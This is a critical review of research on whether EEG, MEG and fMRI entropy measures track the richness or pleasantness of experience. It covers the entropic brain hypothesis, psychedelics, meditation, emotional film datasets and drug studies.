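Spontaneous complexity falls from wakefulness to deep sleep, but people sometimes dream outside rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, the stage best known for dreaming. In *EEG Lempel-Ziv complexity varies with sleep stage*, Aamodt, Nilsen and colleagues (2023) describe an earlier study in which they woke people from the same stage of non-REM sleep and asked whether they had been dreaming. Signal diversity did not differ significantly between dreamers and non-dreamers. However, complexity over the back of the head was higher when dreams were more like perceiving than thinking, so the team tested again whether complexity tracks dream experience, this time in partly sleep-deprived participants. Complexity again varied with sleep stage but did not seem to track dream experience, so a low score during sleep cannot rule out a nightmare.

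### The entropic brain hypothesis

The neuroscientist Robin Carhart-Harris and his colleagues proposed the entropic brain hypothesis in 2014, after scanning the brains of people on psilocybin. They linked richer conscious states to higher entropy in the brain's spontaneous activity. They suggested that the ordinary waking brain is just short of a critical point between order and disorder, and that psychedelics move it closer. In a 2018 revision, Carhart-Harris put more weight on EEG and MEG, where Lempel-Ziv complexity had been sensitive to the effects of psychedelics.

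Carhart-Harris (2026) links entropy to the "felt breadth" of an experience in *The entropic brain today*, the latest version of the hypothesis. He concedes that the earlier emphasis on richness was open to criticism, because deep meditation and near-death experiences can feel vast without containing much. The new wording fits these cases better but makes the hypothesis harder to test. Researchers can assess richness by asking people how many things they saw or thought about, but "breadth" could mean vividness, a sense of space or the loss of a boundary between self and world. For a fair test, researchers would need to settle on a rating scale for breadth before measuring entropy.

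Carhart-Harris calls high-entropy, or "expanded", states "valence non-specific", meaning that they can feel euphoric, dysphoric or both. His examples include awe, mania, panic, stress and early psychosis. He cites a study of THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, in which higher doses raised complexity more and the increase correlated with psychotic symptoms such as disorganised thinking. He suggests that high-entropy states make people more sensitive to their surroundings, which would explain why the same drug can delight people in one setting and terrify them in another.

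He also cites a study in which 28 volunteers took a high dose of psilocybin. Those whose brain entropy rose more tended to report a greater improvement in wellbeing a month later, and psychological insight explained much of the link. This doesn't show that the trip itself was pleasant, because a person could spend it grieving a dead parent and still feel better a month later.

Studies of ketamine give the hypothesis mixed support. Carhart-Harris cites studies of rats and cats in which spontaneous complexity rose at low doses and fell at anaesthetic ones, as he would predict if anaesthetised animals are unconscious. But Farnes and colleagues note that people under ketamine anaesthesia had perturbational complexity scores similar to those of awake people, which suggests that they may be conscious even though they do not respond. Either the animals differ from people in this respect, or the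 two measures give conflicting evidence about whether someone under ketamine is having an experience.

### Signal diversity under ketamine, LSD and psilocybin

The 2018 revision relied heavily on one set of results, reported in *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses* (Schartner, Carhart-Harris and colleagues, 2017). The researchers reanalysed MEG recordings from three experiments, in which 14 people received psilocybin, 19 received ketamine and 15 received LSD. Each person also had a placebo session. The researchers cut the recordings into two-second pieces, estimated the activity at 90 places in the brain, and computed several diversity measures, including the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the signal at each place separately.

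To check whether changes in the power spectrum explained the results, they divided each complexity score by the average score of phase-randomised surrogates. The corrected score was higher on the drug than on placebo for 12 of the 14 people on psilocybin, all 19 on ketamine and 14 of the 15 on LSD. The group difference was significant for ketamine and LSD but not for psilocybin.

Without the correction, the increase was large (more than 0.7 standard deviations) in 57% of people on psilocybin, 74% on ketamine and 93% on LSD, but with it, nobody had a large increase. Much of the original rise therefore probably came from changes in the spectrum, such as the drop in alpha power that all three drugs caused.

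Schartner and colleagues also removed activity above 30 cycles per second, because muscle activity had contaminated some of the LSD recordings. Carhart-Harris warns that such filters can hide real effects, since fast brain activity seems to account for most of the rise in entropy. He may be right, but a rise that remains after filtering is more convincing than a larger one that appears only in unfiltered data.

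After the drugs had worn off, participants rated 14 statements about their experience. None asked directly how pleasant it was, though "I felt a profound inner peace" and "I feared losing control of my mind" come close. The researchers highlighted correlations above 0.5 between these ratings and the increase in diversity:

- On ketamine, all three of the corrected diversity measures correlated with the average of the 14 ratings, and strongly with vivid imagination and a dissolving sense of self.
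- On psilocybin, single-place complexity correlated with the average rating, and with a dissolving self and a distorted sense of space.
- On LSD, only a rating of the drug's intensity, which participants gave in the scanner, correlated with single-place complexity.

No statement correlated consistently with diversity across all three drugs. The average rating is also a poor measure of valence, because peace and fear both raise it. A very peaceful experience could therefore have the same average as a very frightening one.

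Some of these correlations may be due to chance. Three diversity measures, 16 ratings (the 14 statements, their average and the intensity in the scanner) and three drugs give 144 correlations. In samples this small, about four would exceed 0.5 even if none of the ratings were related to diversity. Schartner and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory. The LSD ratings were also badly timed, since participants described the peak of the trip, about two hours before the scan.

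The link with intensity is the best supported of these. Timmermann, Roseman and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain effects of DMT assessed via EEG-fMRI*, found that complexity rose with the intensity ratings participants gave during the experience. Bliss has been linked to synaptic gain, which is an estimate of how strongly neurons respond to their input, not a measure of diversity. According to *A unified model of ketamine's dissociative and psychedelic properties*, people who reported more bliss on ketamine had a larger drop in synaptic gain in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, and a study of psilocybin found the same.

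### Whether different entropy measures agree

Researchers use the phrase "brain entropy" for many different measures. Thirteen fMRI studies of psychedelics had used 14 of them, and no two studies had used the same one. McCulloch, Olsen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-metric evaluations of acute psychedelic effects on fMRI brain entropy*, computed all 14 on new data from 28 healthy people. They scanned each person before psilocybin and several times afterwards, for 121 scans in total. At each scan, they took a blood sample to measure the drug level and asked how intense the effects were. They repeated the analysis with seven ways of cleaning the data.

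Five measures rose fairly consistently with the drug's effects, eight showed no consistent change, and Lempel-Ziv complexity rose only in some analyses. The measures also correlated only weakly with each other, so McCulloch and colleagues conclude that they do not measure a single underlying property.

Normalised global spatial complexity is higher when the brain's activity is spread more evenly over different spatial patterns. It correlated at 0.47 with the drug level in the blood and 0.52 with the intensity of the experience, and the result held with every data-cleaning method. The entropy of the number of connections each brain region had showed a correlation of 0.00 in the main analysis.

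Some results changed direction depending on the time scale or filtering. Sample entropy at the shortest time scale rose with the drug's effects in 7 of 17 brain networks, but at the longest scale it fell in 14 of them. Another measure, based on moment-to-moment correlations between networks, rose in 35 of 36 comparisons, but in 8 of the 36 the relation became negative when the researchers stopped filtering out faster fluctuations.

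Carhart-Harris argues that some fMRI measures are bad at detecting the effect, and recommends spatial ones because fMRI is slow but spatially precise. His case is reasonable for normalised global spatial complexity, which detected the effect in this independent sample. But if researchers keep only the measures that rise under psychedelics, they can no longer count the rise as evidence for the hypothesis. The same problem would affect a claim about valence, because 14 measures and seven cleaning methods give a researcher 98 chances to find a coincidental correlation with pleasantness.

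### Experience with almost no content

If entropy tracked richness, very simple experiences should have low entropy. In *Minimal Phenomenal Experience*, Metzinger looks for the simplest possible kind of conscious experience, starting from meditators' reports of "pure consciousness". He assumes this experience involves no sense of self, time or location in space, and leaves open whether it exists. He doubts that it is literally empty. On his theory, it represents the activity of a brainstem system that controls how alert the brain is.

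Mago, Lopez-Sola and colleagues (2026), in *The Complex Brain Hypothesis*, argue that states with almost no content are a problem for the entropic brain hypothesis, because entropy seems to be high in some of them as well as in psychedelic states full of images and thoughts. Their two main examples are jhana and the experience caused by 5-MeO-DMT. Jhana is a state of deep absorption in Buddhist meditation, in which a single object of attention excludes everything else. 5-MeO-DMT is a psychedelic that often produces a uniform state instead of vivid scenes.

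Their solution is to measure richness by how far the brain's beliefs move when new sensory evidence arrives. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from posterior to prior, which Yanagisawa called novelty:

richness ∝ KL(posterior ‖ prior)

Mago and colleagues call this quantity "complexity", but it is largely unrelated to Lempel-Ziv complexity, which they treat as a measure of entropy. They propose that the brain's expectations become less precise in both kinds of state, which raises entropy. In a content-rich psychedelic state, the senses still have a strong influence and move beliefs far from expectations, whereas in absorption they have little influence, so beliefs stay where they were.

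A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose someone expects a room to be 20°C, and their skin signals 21°C. All beliefs are Gaussian, and the ± figures in the table are standard deviations.

| | Ordinary waking | Content-rich psychedelic state | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation (prior) | 20 ± 0.5 | 20 ± 1 | 20 ± 1 |
| Signal from the skin | 21 ± 0.5 | 21 ± 0.5 | 21 ± 2 |
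| Resulting belief (posterior) | 20.5 ± 0.35 | 20.8 ± 0.45 | 20.2 ± 0.89 |
| Entropy of the resulting belief | 0.55 bits | 0.89 bits | 1.89 bits |
| Divergence from the expectation | 0.86 bits | 1.05 bits | 0.05 bits |

Mago and colleagues want to explain why entropy is higher than usual in both altered states, but the divergence is higher in one and almost zero in the other.

But this result depends on how surprising the signal is. If the skin signals 22°C instead, the divergence is 3.0 bits in ordinary waking and 2.4 bits in the psychedelic state, because a surprising signal departs less from a vague expectation than from a precise one. So loosening expectations doesn't always increase the divergence, even if the senses stay as precise as before. To predict richness, Mago and colleagues would need to specify how surprising the signals typically are.

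They also use an analogy with cream in coffee. Entropy keeps rising as the two mix, but the visible pattern is simple at first, becomes complicated as the cream swirls, and is simple again when everything is brown. High entropy can therefore go with either an elaborate pattern or a plain one, depending on how closely someone looks.

Their hypothesis is harder to test than the entropic one because EEG measures the entropy of brain activity, not how far a person's beliefs have moved. Mago and colleagues suggest using better estimates of Kolmogorov complexity, but these would still be computed from brain signals. They also think the perturbational complexity index could help distinguish jhana from anaesthesia, since both have little content, but say researchers still need to test this directly in jhana.

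The theory also looks too flexible. In nondual awareness, a meditative state without the usual division between self and world, Mago and colleagues expect the brain's model to be very simple and entropy to be low. They cite a recording of one experienced meditator whose Lempel-Ziv complexity fell. But they also say the model is simple in jhana, where they expect high entropy. Unless they can say in advance which simple states should have high entropy and which should have low, the theory would fit either result.

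### Evidence from meditation and 5-MeO-DMT

The conflict over contentless states depends on how strong the evidence is that entropy rises in them. Mago and colleagues cite six studies of meditators as evidence of a rise, but don't report the studies' sample sizes or any ratings of bliss. They call the evidence for a rise under 5-MeO-DMT tentative.

Timmermann, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring 5-MeO-DMT as a pharmacological model for deconstructed consciousness*, compared EEG before and after the drug in ten people. Alpha power fell across most of the head, and power in the somewhat faster beta band fell at the back. They saw no difference between the power spectra of people whose sense of self had vanished completely and those of the others. They averaged the EEG over the whole experience and did not ask for ratings during it, so they could not match empty or blissful moments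 to the brain activity at the time. Carhart-Harris adds that 5-MeO-DMT produces large slow waves and also increases fast activity, which makes its effect on entropy harder to interpret.

Other kinds of meditation also seem to raise complexity, but they are not necessarily low in content. In *Meditation induces shifts in neural oscillations, brain complexity, and critical dynamics*, MEG recordings of expert Buddhist monks were more complex than at rest both when the monks focused on one object and when they observed whatever came to mind. *Mindfulness meditation styles differently modulate source-level MEG microstate dynamics and complexity* measured the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the order in which brief patterns of brain activity followed each other. It was lowest at rest, higher during focused attention and highest during open monitoring. Open monitoring lets in more sensations and thoughts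 than focused attention, so richness could explain why its complexity was higher. It is less clear why complexity was higher during focused attention than at rest, since people's minds often wander at rest. Carhart-Harris reports that, in fMRI, experienced meditators' brain activity shifted towards the finer spatial patterns typical of psychedelics, but only during intense meditation.

Even recordings of people practising jhana do not all suggest high entropy. *The Human Default Consciousness and Its Disruption* presents EEG from very experienced meditators, none of whom claimed complete mastery of jhana. Some recordings contained slow waves and seizure-like bursts. Such large, regular waves would normally lower Lempel-Ziv complexity, as epileptic seizures do. A session's average entropy could therefore depend on how much of it these waves take up.

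Across these states, entropy does not consistently rise with either the amount of content in an experience or its pleasantness. The results from sleep and content-rich psychedelic states fit a link with content, but the reported rise in jhana does not. That rise would fit a link with pleasantness, because Buddhist texts describe the first jhanas as joyful, but panic and stress also seem to raise entropy.

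The jhanas could provide a more direct test, since the same texts describe the fourth as neither pleasant nor unpleasant. If entropy followed pleasantness, it should drop from the joyful early jhanas to the neutral fourth. Testing this would require recordings in which a recognisable signature or a reliable report identified each jhana. *The Human Default Consciousness and Its Disruption* describes a pilot study from 2010 to 2014 that found no clear EEG signatures matching meditators' reports of the different jhanas.

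## Brain entropy while people watch pleasant and unpleasant films

Researchers often use film clips to compare pleasant and unpleasant experiences. In *Entropy of the Multi-Channel EEG Recordings Identifies the Distributed Signatures*, Keshmiri, Shiomi and Ishiguro (2019) found that EEG entropy differed between negative, neutral and positive clips, and was highest during the negative ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if higher entropy simply felt better.

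### Three averages and a linear model

The recordings came from SEED, a public dataset from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Fifteen Chinese volunteers, averaging 23 years old, wore 62 electrodes while they watched fifteen Chinese film clips of about four minutes each. The SEED team chose five clips to evoke negative feelings, five neutral and five positive. These were the best-rated clips of each kind from a larger pool rated by twenty other people. The team used a personality questionnaire to pick volunteers who were outgoing and had stable moods, because such people seem to respond to emotional material more reliably. The results may not hold for people with other temperaments.

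Keshmiri and colleagues used one session per person and left out one volunteer whose voltages were too unsteady. They cut every recording to 37,000 samples, or about three minutes, and estimated the differential entropy at each electrode for each clip. Their method uses the distances between neighbouring values, so it doesn't assume the voltages follow a bell-shaped curve. They then averaged each electrode's estimates over the five clips of each kind, which left 62 numbers per person for each kind of film. The volunteers had reported what they felt after each clip, but Keshmiri and colleagues sorted the recordings by the feeling the clip was meant to evoke.

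Across the 14 people and all electrodes, mean entropy was 6.45 for negative clips, 6.10 for positive clips and 5.17 for neutral clips. Keshmiri and colleagues also trained a linear model to identify the kind of film, using a weighted sum of the entropy at each electrode to score each kind. They trained it on 13 people and tested it on the fourteenth, repeating this so that each person was tested once. With three test cases per person, the model got about 33 of 42 right (78.5%), compared with 33.3% for guessing. It was most accurate for negative and neutral films, and fairly often misclassified positive films as negative.

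Average entropy was highest for negative films, lower for positive films and lowest for neutral films, with the positive average about 73% of the way from neutral to negative. If entropy followed valence, the neutral average would have fallen between the other two. Arousal alone could produce the observed order. In *Measuring Realistic Emotional Perception With EEG* (2025), 45 people gave average arousal ratings of 6.81 to unpleasant videos, 5.98 to pleasant ones and 4.22 to neutral ones, which puts the pleasant videos 68% of the way from neutral to unpleasant. The two studies used different videos and different people, so the close match is partly luck, but the order is the same. Keshmiri and colleagues suggest that emotional films demand more attention and processing, which is an explanation based on intensity.

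The positive films had the middle average entropy, so the averages also fit an inverted U, in which pleasantness peaks at a middle level of complexity. Three averages are too few to distinguish this from an effect of arousal, but calm, pleasant films could help. If entropy follows arousal, entropy during a film of a quiet beach should be about as low as during a neutral film, whereas under an inverted U it should still be in the middle.

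### How many observations there were

The differences between the three averages were highly significant, but the test counted every electrode as a separate observation, which greatly overstated the amount of independent data. Fourteen people with 62 electrodes each give 868 values per condition, or 2,604 for all three. The test had 2,603 degrees of freedom, a number based on how many values are treated as independent. Electrodes on the same head pick up many of the same sources, so if one person clenches their jaw, dozens of the values can rise together.

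A fairer test would average each person's 62 values and compare 14 people. If all 14 had higher entropy for negative films than for neutral ones, chance would produce a result that one-sided only about once in 8,000 experiments. If only 10 did, chance would produce a split at least that uneven almost one time in five. Keshmiri and colleagues do not report how many of the 14 did. The test of the linear model is more convincing because the model was tested on a person it had not been trained on. It classified 33 of 42 cases correctly, far more than the 14 expected from guessing.

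Keshmiri and colleagues also argue that pleasant and unpleasant are not opposite ends of one scale. They reason that opposites should produce opposite brain activity, but the entropies for positive and negative films correlated at +0.67 across people and electrodes. This is weak evidence, because an electrode over thin bone records larger voltages during every film, which would make the correlation positive whatever the films felt like. A better test would correlate the change in entropy from neutral to positive films with the change from neutral to negative films, using different neutral clips for each so that the two changes don't share the same noise.

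### Amplitude, muscles and eye movements

Differential entropy rises with the logarithm of amplitude, so each gap between averages corresponds to a ratio of amplitudes. The ratio is 2 to the power of the gap if the entropy is in bits, and *e* to the power of the gap if it is in nats, which use natural logarithms. Keshmiri and colleagues do not state which unit they used.

| Comparison | Entropy gap | Amplitude ratio if in bits | Amplitude ratio if in nats |
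|---|---|---|---|
| Negative to neutral | 1.28 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Positive to neutral | 0.93 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Negative to positive | 0.35 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

If the films changed only the size of the voltages and no other aspect of their variability, amplitude differences this large would account for the whole result. An amplitude ratio of 2.4 means almost six times the power, which is probably more than brain activity alone would produce when someone watches a sad film instead of a dull one.

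The differences from neutral may be smaller than this. Another analysis in the same paper gives a difference of 0.70 for negative films and 0.33 for positive films, which implies a neutral average of about 5.77 rather than 5.17. Negative films would then have 1.6 or 2.0 times the amplitude of neutral ones, and positive films would be about halfway between the two. One of the figures may be a misprint. The significance tests fit 5.17 better, because the test value is 23.3 for positive versus neutral films but only 9.7 for negative versus positive films. If those differences were 0.33 and 0.36, the test values should have been similar. The order of the three conditions is the same either way.

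Muscle activity could raise the amplitude during both kinds of emotional film, because people smile at one and frown at the other. Keshmiri and colleagues kept frequencies up to 75 cycles per second, which include strong muscle signals, and describe no step for removing those signals. *Cross-Subject Emotion Recognition Using Fused Entropy Features of EEG* (2022) reports a similar pattern. At an electrode near the right temple, entropy in the gamma band (fast activity, above roughly 30 cycles per second) was higher during positive and negative films than during neutral ones. The paper attributes this to greater brain activity, but a jaw muscle lies under that part of the scalp, and its activity would look much the same in the recording.

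Muscle activity probably doesn't fully explain Keshmiri's result. At 16 electrodes, all three conditions differed from one another, in the same order as the overall averages. Most of these electrodes were near the midline or the top of the head, where muscle activity is usually weakest. This doesn't rule muscle out, because strong muscle activity spreads across the scalp, and the readings at the temples may have varied too much between people to show a consistent order.

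Eye movements also produce large voltages, especially at the forehead. *Quantifying emotion-dependent brain–eye interactions during audiovisual emotional stimulation* (2026) compares example clips that were pleasant or unpleasant and high or low in arousal. Viewers' eyes moved widely from side to side during the high-arousal pleasant clip but stayed close to the centre of the screen during the high-arousal unpleasant one. A measure could therefore separate pleasant from unpleasant films at equal arousal by detecting where people looked. But larger eye movements during the pleasant clip would not easily explain why Keshmiri's negative films had the highest entropy.

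To check how much of the result comes from amplitude, researchers could recompute the entropy after dividing each recording by its standard deviation. This would remove differences in amplitude and leave only differences in the shape of the distribution. They could also retrain the linear model on the logarithm of the variance at each electrode. If the model still classified 78% of cases correctly, there would be no reason to describe the result in terms of entropy.

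### Everyone saw the same fifteen clips

The linear model was tested on new viewers, but they watched the same films. Suppose the neutral clips were mostly slow landscape shots and the negative ones had crowds and shouting. The model could learn how brains respond to crowds and shouting, and it would classify a new viewer's responses correctly even if that viewer felt nothing. More viewers would not solve this, because they would all watch the same five clips of each kind.

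In *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, Xu and Plataniotis (2026) measured how much this matters for more powerful classifiers. They tested whether a simple model could identify which SEED clip a person was watching from the internal representations of published neural networks. It was right 40% of the time with one network and 44% with another. Guessing would be right 7% of the time, and knowing only the clip's emotion would raise that to at most 20%.

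Xu and Plataniotis then sorted the fifteen clips into five arbitrary groups, each with one negative, one neutral and one positive clip, so a clip's emotion gave no clue to its group. When tested on recordings from new people, the networks identified the group more accurately for clips used in training than for new clips, by 39 and 47 percentage points. They had learned to recognise individual clips from brain activity, even in people whose recordings were not used in training.

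Xu and Plataniotis also tested the networks' emotion labels on new people watching new clips. On SEED, accuracy was about 12 percentage points lower than for new people watching familiar clips. The true drop is probably larger, because the first stage of each network had already been trained on all the clips.

The most relevant figures for valence come from FACED, a larger dataset with 123 people and 28 clips. Xu and Plataniotis removed the neutral clips and trained three networks to distinguish positive clips from negative ones, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They also trained each network on shuffled labels, which contain no information about emotion.

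| Network | Familiar clips | New clips | New clips, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLISA | 71.7% | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| MSHCL | 76.4% | 74.0% | 58.4% |
| DAEST | 81.8% | 61.0% | 60.1% |

The scores with shuffled labels are above 50% because each network's result comes from the version that did best on the test data, which inflates the score. On new clips, CLISA and DAEST did no better, or barely better, with real labels than with shuffled ones, so there is little evidence that they could identify valence for new films. MSHCL did about 16 points better with real labels, so some information that separates pleasant from unpleasant films seems to carry over to new people and new films, although it could be about arousal.

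Results from several SEED datasets are less independent than they look. Each dataset has only 15 or 16 participants, and according to *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2026), nobody knows how many people took part in more than one.

Keshmiri's model could lose a lot of accuracy on new clips, because every test case was an average over the same five clips used in training. Xu and Plataniotis's results don't show how much it would lose, because the networks they tested don't use a single entropy score. Researchers could measure the loss by training Keshmiri's model on three clips of each kind and testing it on the other two.

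### Other measures give other orders

In an earlier experiment, Aftanas, Lotova and colleagues recorded EEG from 76 people during negative, positive and neutral film clips (*Nonlinear forecasting measurements of the human EEG during evoked emotions*, 1997). They measured how well the earlier part of each signal predicted what came next. Negative films made the EEG at the back of the head more predictable than neutral or positive films did, while positive films made the EEG more predictable towards the front.

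At the back of the head, the signal was most predictable, and therefore least diverse, during the negative films, but in Keshmiri's study entropy was highest during the negative films. These results don't necessarily conflict, because large, regular waves are easy to predict but have high differential entropy.

Tonoyan, Looney and colleagues (2016), in *Discriminating Multiple Emotional States from EEG Using a Data-Adaptive, Multiscale Information-Theoretic Approach*, describe another result from Aftanas's group. The correlation dimension, roughly the number of independent variables needed to reproduce a signal, was higher for both positive and negative emotions than for neutral viewing. This again looks more like an effect of intensity than of valence.

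Tonoyan and colleagues showed 30 people four film clips in French, one each for anger, tenderness, sadness and amusement. They computed multiscale sample entropy from two electrodes over the front of the head. They removed activity above 30 cycles per second, which reduces interference from muscles, and corrected for eye movements. The entropy curves distinguished the emotions, while ordinary power in the frequency bands did not.

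Tenderness, a pleasant emotion, had lower entropy than anger but higher entropy than sadness, so the order of the curves does not match valence. Each emotion had only one clip, so the differences may also come from the clips themselves. The "anger" clip, from the film *Sleepers*, allows a comparison without this problem because it made 14 people angry and disgusted the other 16. Entropy was higher in the angry group, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Both feelings were unpleasant, so this comparison doesn't show anything about valence. A clip that amused half its viewers and disgusted the other half would be more informative.

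Tonoyan and colleagues found no significant relation between entropy and arousal, but their test could easily have missed one. They gave each participant arousal scores drawn at random from other people's ratings of the clips in an earlier study, so the scores would not show if one viewer was much more excited than another. The order of the entropy curves did match the order of the clips' average arousal once the researchers used only the last 50 seconds of the amusing clip, where its punchline comes.

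The main fMRI evidence comes from Rubin, Fekete and Mujica-Parodi (2013), in *Optimizing Complexity Measures for fMRI Data*. They scanned 11 people who were watching the first 42 minutes of the television series *Lost*. Immediately afterwards, the viewers rated how pleasant and how exciting they had found each of 200 short scenes. Rubin and colleagues divided the episode into fifteen overlapping ten-minute windows and computed complexity in brain areas that responded similarly across viewers, mostly visual and auditory areas. Most of their complexity measures were higher when the episode was calm and pleasant than when it was exciting and unpleasant.

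We can't tell from this whether complexity followed valence or arousal, because the exciting scenes in this episode were also the unpleasant ones. The correlation between excitement and unpleasantness across windows was 0.92. The fifteen ten-minute windows also overlap, so they contain less information than fifteen independent ones would. Only four fit into 42 minutes without overlapping, and with four independent points, even a correlation of 0.94 would not be significant at the usual 5% level.

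The word "complexity" is also misleading here. Rubin and colleagues put all their measures on the scale of the Hurst exponent, H, which describes how a signal's fluctuations change with time scale. One version is

H = (β − 1)/2

where β is how steeply power falls as frequency rises. If β increases from 1 to 2, H rises from 0 to 0.5. A higher H therefore means that slow fluctuations make up more of the signal, which usually lowers its sample entropy and Lempel-Ziv complexity. The "more complex" activity during pleasant scenes was probably smoother and more predictable. On that reading, unpleasant and exciting scenes went with more irregular activity, and the direction could agree with Keshmiri's result after all.

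Even a consistent relation would be hard to use across hospitals. Rubin and colleagues ran the same task on two scanners from different manufacturers, with 22 people on one and 12 on the other. The groups were similar in age, sex and anxiety, but nearly all the Hurst estimates differed strongly between the scanners. If a hospital used a cutoff from another hospital's scanner, it could mistake a difference between machines for a difference in mood.

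### Films with matched arousal

Pleasant and unpleasant films can be similarly arousing. *One-Minute Silent Video Clips* (2025) presents 160 rated clips. Average arousal did not differ significantly between the 55 negative clips (5.60) and the 52 positive ones (5.38), while the neutral clips averaged 4.39. The negative and positive groups were also about equally far from the middle of the valence scale, at 3.09 and 6.72 out of 9. Because the clips are silent, shouting or sad music cannot explain a difference between the two groups. Comparing brain entropy between these groups would remove most of the effect of average arousal, though viewers would still need to give their own ratings.

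Researchers can also choose films that cover all four combinations of high or low arousal and pleasant or unpleasant content. *Electroencephalography-Based Emotion Recognition Using Auditory Stimulation for Affective Brain–Computer Interfaces* (2026) uses clips meant to evoke happiness, calm, fear and sadness. A measure that follows valence should separate happiness and calm from fear and sadness, while one that follows arousal should group happiness with fear. Many experimenters still use less informative comparisons. For example, the threatening clip in *Condition-related dynamics of EEG inter-subject synchrony during naturalistic threat viewing* (2026) was both more unpleasant and more arousing than the neutral one, so a difference in the brain measure between the two clips could reflect either.

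An experiment by Jie and colleagues, which Tonoyan and colleagues describe, comes closest to an arousal-matched test of entropy. A classifier used sample entropy from electrodes at the front of the head to distinguish positive from negative high-arousal emotions, and it was right 80% of the time. This is better evidence for a link with valence than Keshmiri's averages, because arousal was high in both conditions and sample entropy does not depend on amplitude. However, Jie and colleagues excluded people whose reported feelings did not match the intended ones, which probably made the task easier. Muscle activity from smiling and frowning also particularly affects recordings at the front of the head, so the result needs a replication with new clips and separate recordings of the face muscles.

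### One global number and a pattern of many

Keshmiri's linear model gave separate weights to 62 entropy values and could subtract one from another, so it could use differences between electrodes to identify valence even though the average entropy did not reveal it. Suppose a recording has only two electrodes. Entropy is 6 at the left electrode and 5 at the right during pleasant films, and 5 at the left and 6 at the right during unpleasant ones. The average is 5.5 in both cases, but left minus right is +1 for pleasant films and −1 for unpleasant ones, so a model that subtracts them is always correct.

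The real results suggest something similar. When Keshmiri and colleagues gave the model only the 16 electrodes that followed the order of the overall averages, its accuracy dropped by about 12.5 percentage points. The gap between the averages for negative and positive films was also small compared with the spread of the values (standard deviation about 0.92). If the values are roughly bell-shaped, guessing "negative" whenever a single value was above the midpoint between the two averages would be right a little under 60% of the time. Comparing each person's average with their own scores for other films might do better, but Keshmiri and colleagues do not report that test.

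If differences in entropy between electrodes identify pleasant films, this may be only because entropy measures how active each part of the brain is, and different parts are active during pleasant films. This explanation doesn't assume that pleasantness consists in more diverse brain activity. Support for that theory would have to come from the overall level of entropy, which was higher for unpleasant films in Keshmiri's study.

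Researchers who read valence from brain activity without using entropy have also moved from studying single regions to studying patterns. Kristen Lindquist and colleagues pooled 914 experimental comparisons from 6,827 participants and, as Keshmiri and colleagues report, found no single region that responded only to positive or only to negative feelings. In 2014, Junichi Chikazoe and colleagues used fMRI while people looked at pictures and tasted liquids. They found patterns in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, that varied with how pleasant the experience was. Patterns from the pictures also helped to predict how pleasant people found the tastes. Recognising the stimulus is unlikely to explain this, because pictures and tastes have almost nothing in common except how pleasant or unpleasant they are.

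In 2022, Marta Čeko and colleagues compared painful heat, painful pressure, unpleasant pictures and unpleasant sounds. One pattern of brain activity predicted how bad people felt across all four, while other patterns did so for only one kind of stimulus. This is good evidence for a shared component of unpleasant feeling. But the study included no pleasant stimuli, so the shared pattern might also respond to intense pleasure, and it isn't yet a measure of valence as a whole.

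Entropy has not passed a comparable test of transfer. One such test would be to train two models on brain recordings made during films, then use them to predict how pleasant different people find tastes. The first model would use the logarithm of the power at each electrode, and the second would also use a single number, the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the whole recording. If this complexity adds information about valence, the second model should predict the ratings better.

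## Mood and complexity under drugs, in depression and in pain

Some drugs change how people feel without changing the complexity of their brain activity. *Neural complexity is increased after low doses of LSD* (Murray, Frohlich and colleagues, 2024) compared three drugs in 73 healthy volunteers. All three affected mood, but only LSD raised Lempel-Ziv complexity.

### LSD, THC and methamphetamine

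Twenty-one people took LSD, 23 took THC and 29 took the stimulant methamphetamine. Each person received a placebo, a low dose and a higher dose on separate laboratory visits, in random order and without knowing which was which. The LSD doses were only 13 and 26 micrograms, whereas a full psychedelic dose often exceeds 100. The researchers recorded five minutes of eyes-closed EEG when they expected the drug's effects to peak. They also asked whether people felt a drug effect, and used a questionnaire to measure anxiety and elation.

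The table shows rough standardised effects, calculated by dividing each published F value by the number of people and taking the square root. A value of 1 means the average change was as large as the standard deviation of the changes across people.

| Drug | Felt a drug effect | Anxiety | Elation | Lempel-Ziv complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSD | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| THC | 1.90 | 0.98 | No significant rise | No significant change |
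| Methamphetamine | 0.55 | No significant rise | 0.68 | No significant change |

People became more anxious on THC and more elated on methamphetamine, but complexity did not clearly change on either drug. This comes fairly close to one half of a double dissociation, a change in valence without a change in complexity. However, a study of 23 people would detect a true effect size of 0.6 nearly 80% of the time but one of 0.3 only about a quarter of the time, so it could have missed a small change in complexity.

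LSD is a less convincing example of complexity rising without a change in pleasantness, because it also raised anxiety and elation, by about the same amount. People who felt more elated on the higher dose also felt more anxious. Their overall pleasantness may have stayed the same, but the researchers didn't ask about it directly. The lower dose seems a better example because people could not reliably tell it from placebo, but it may not have raised complexity. The evidence that LSD raised complexity is a trend across placebo and both doses, which could come mostly from the higher dose.

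Murray and colleagues also found no correlation between complexity on the higher LSD dose and any rating, including anxiety, elation and the strength of the drug effect. With 21 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.43 to be significant, so a true correlation of 0.3 would usually go undetected. The ratings may also have missed small changes in richness. *Microdoses of LSD enhance neural complexity, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) quotes Murray as saying that the team did not ask about subtle effects, such as a sharper sense of smell.

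One brain measure did go with elation. LSD reduced power in the delta and theta bands (slow activity from 1 to 8 cycles per second), and people with larger reductions felt more elated. Alertness could explain this. *Inter-individual variability in neural response to low doses of LSD* points out that slow activity also falls after caffeine and the stimulant dexamphetamine. Elation combines pleasure with high arousal, so someone who becomes more alert may score higher on elation without feeling much more pleasure. Methamphetamine also raised elation, but the EEG changes it caused were increases in faster activity, from the alpha band upwards. A fall in slow activity is therefore unlikely to be a general marker of elation.

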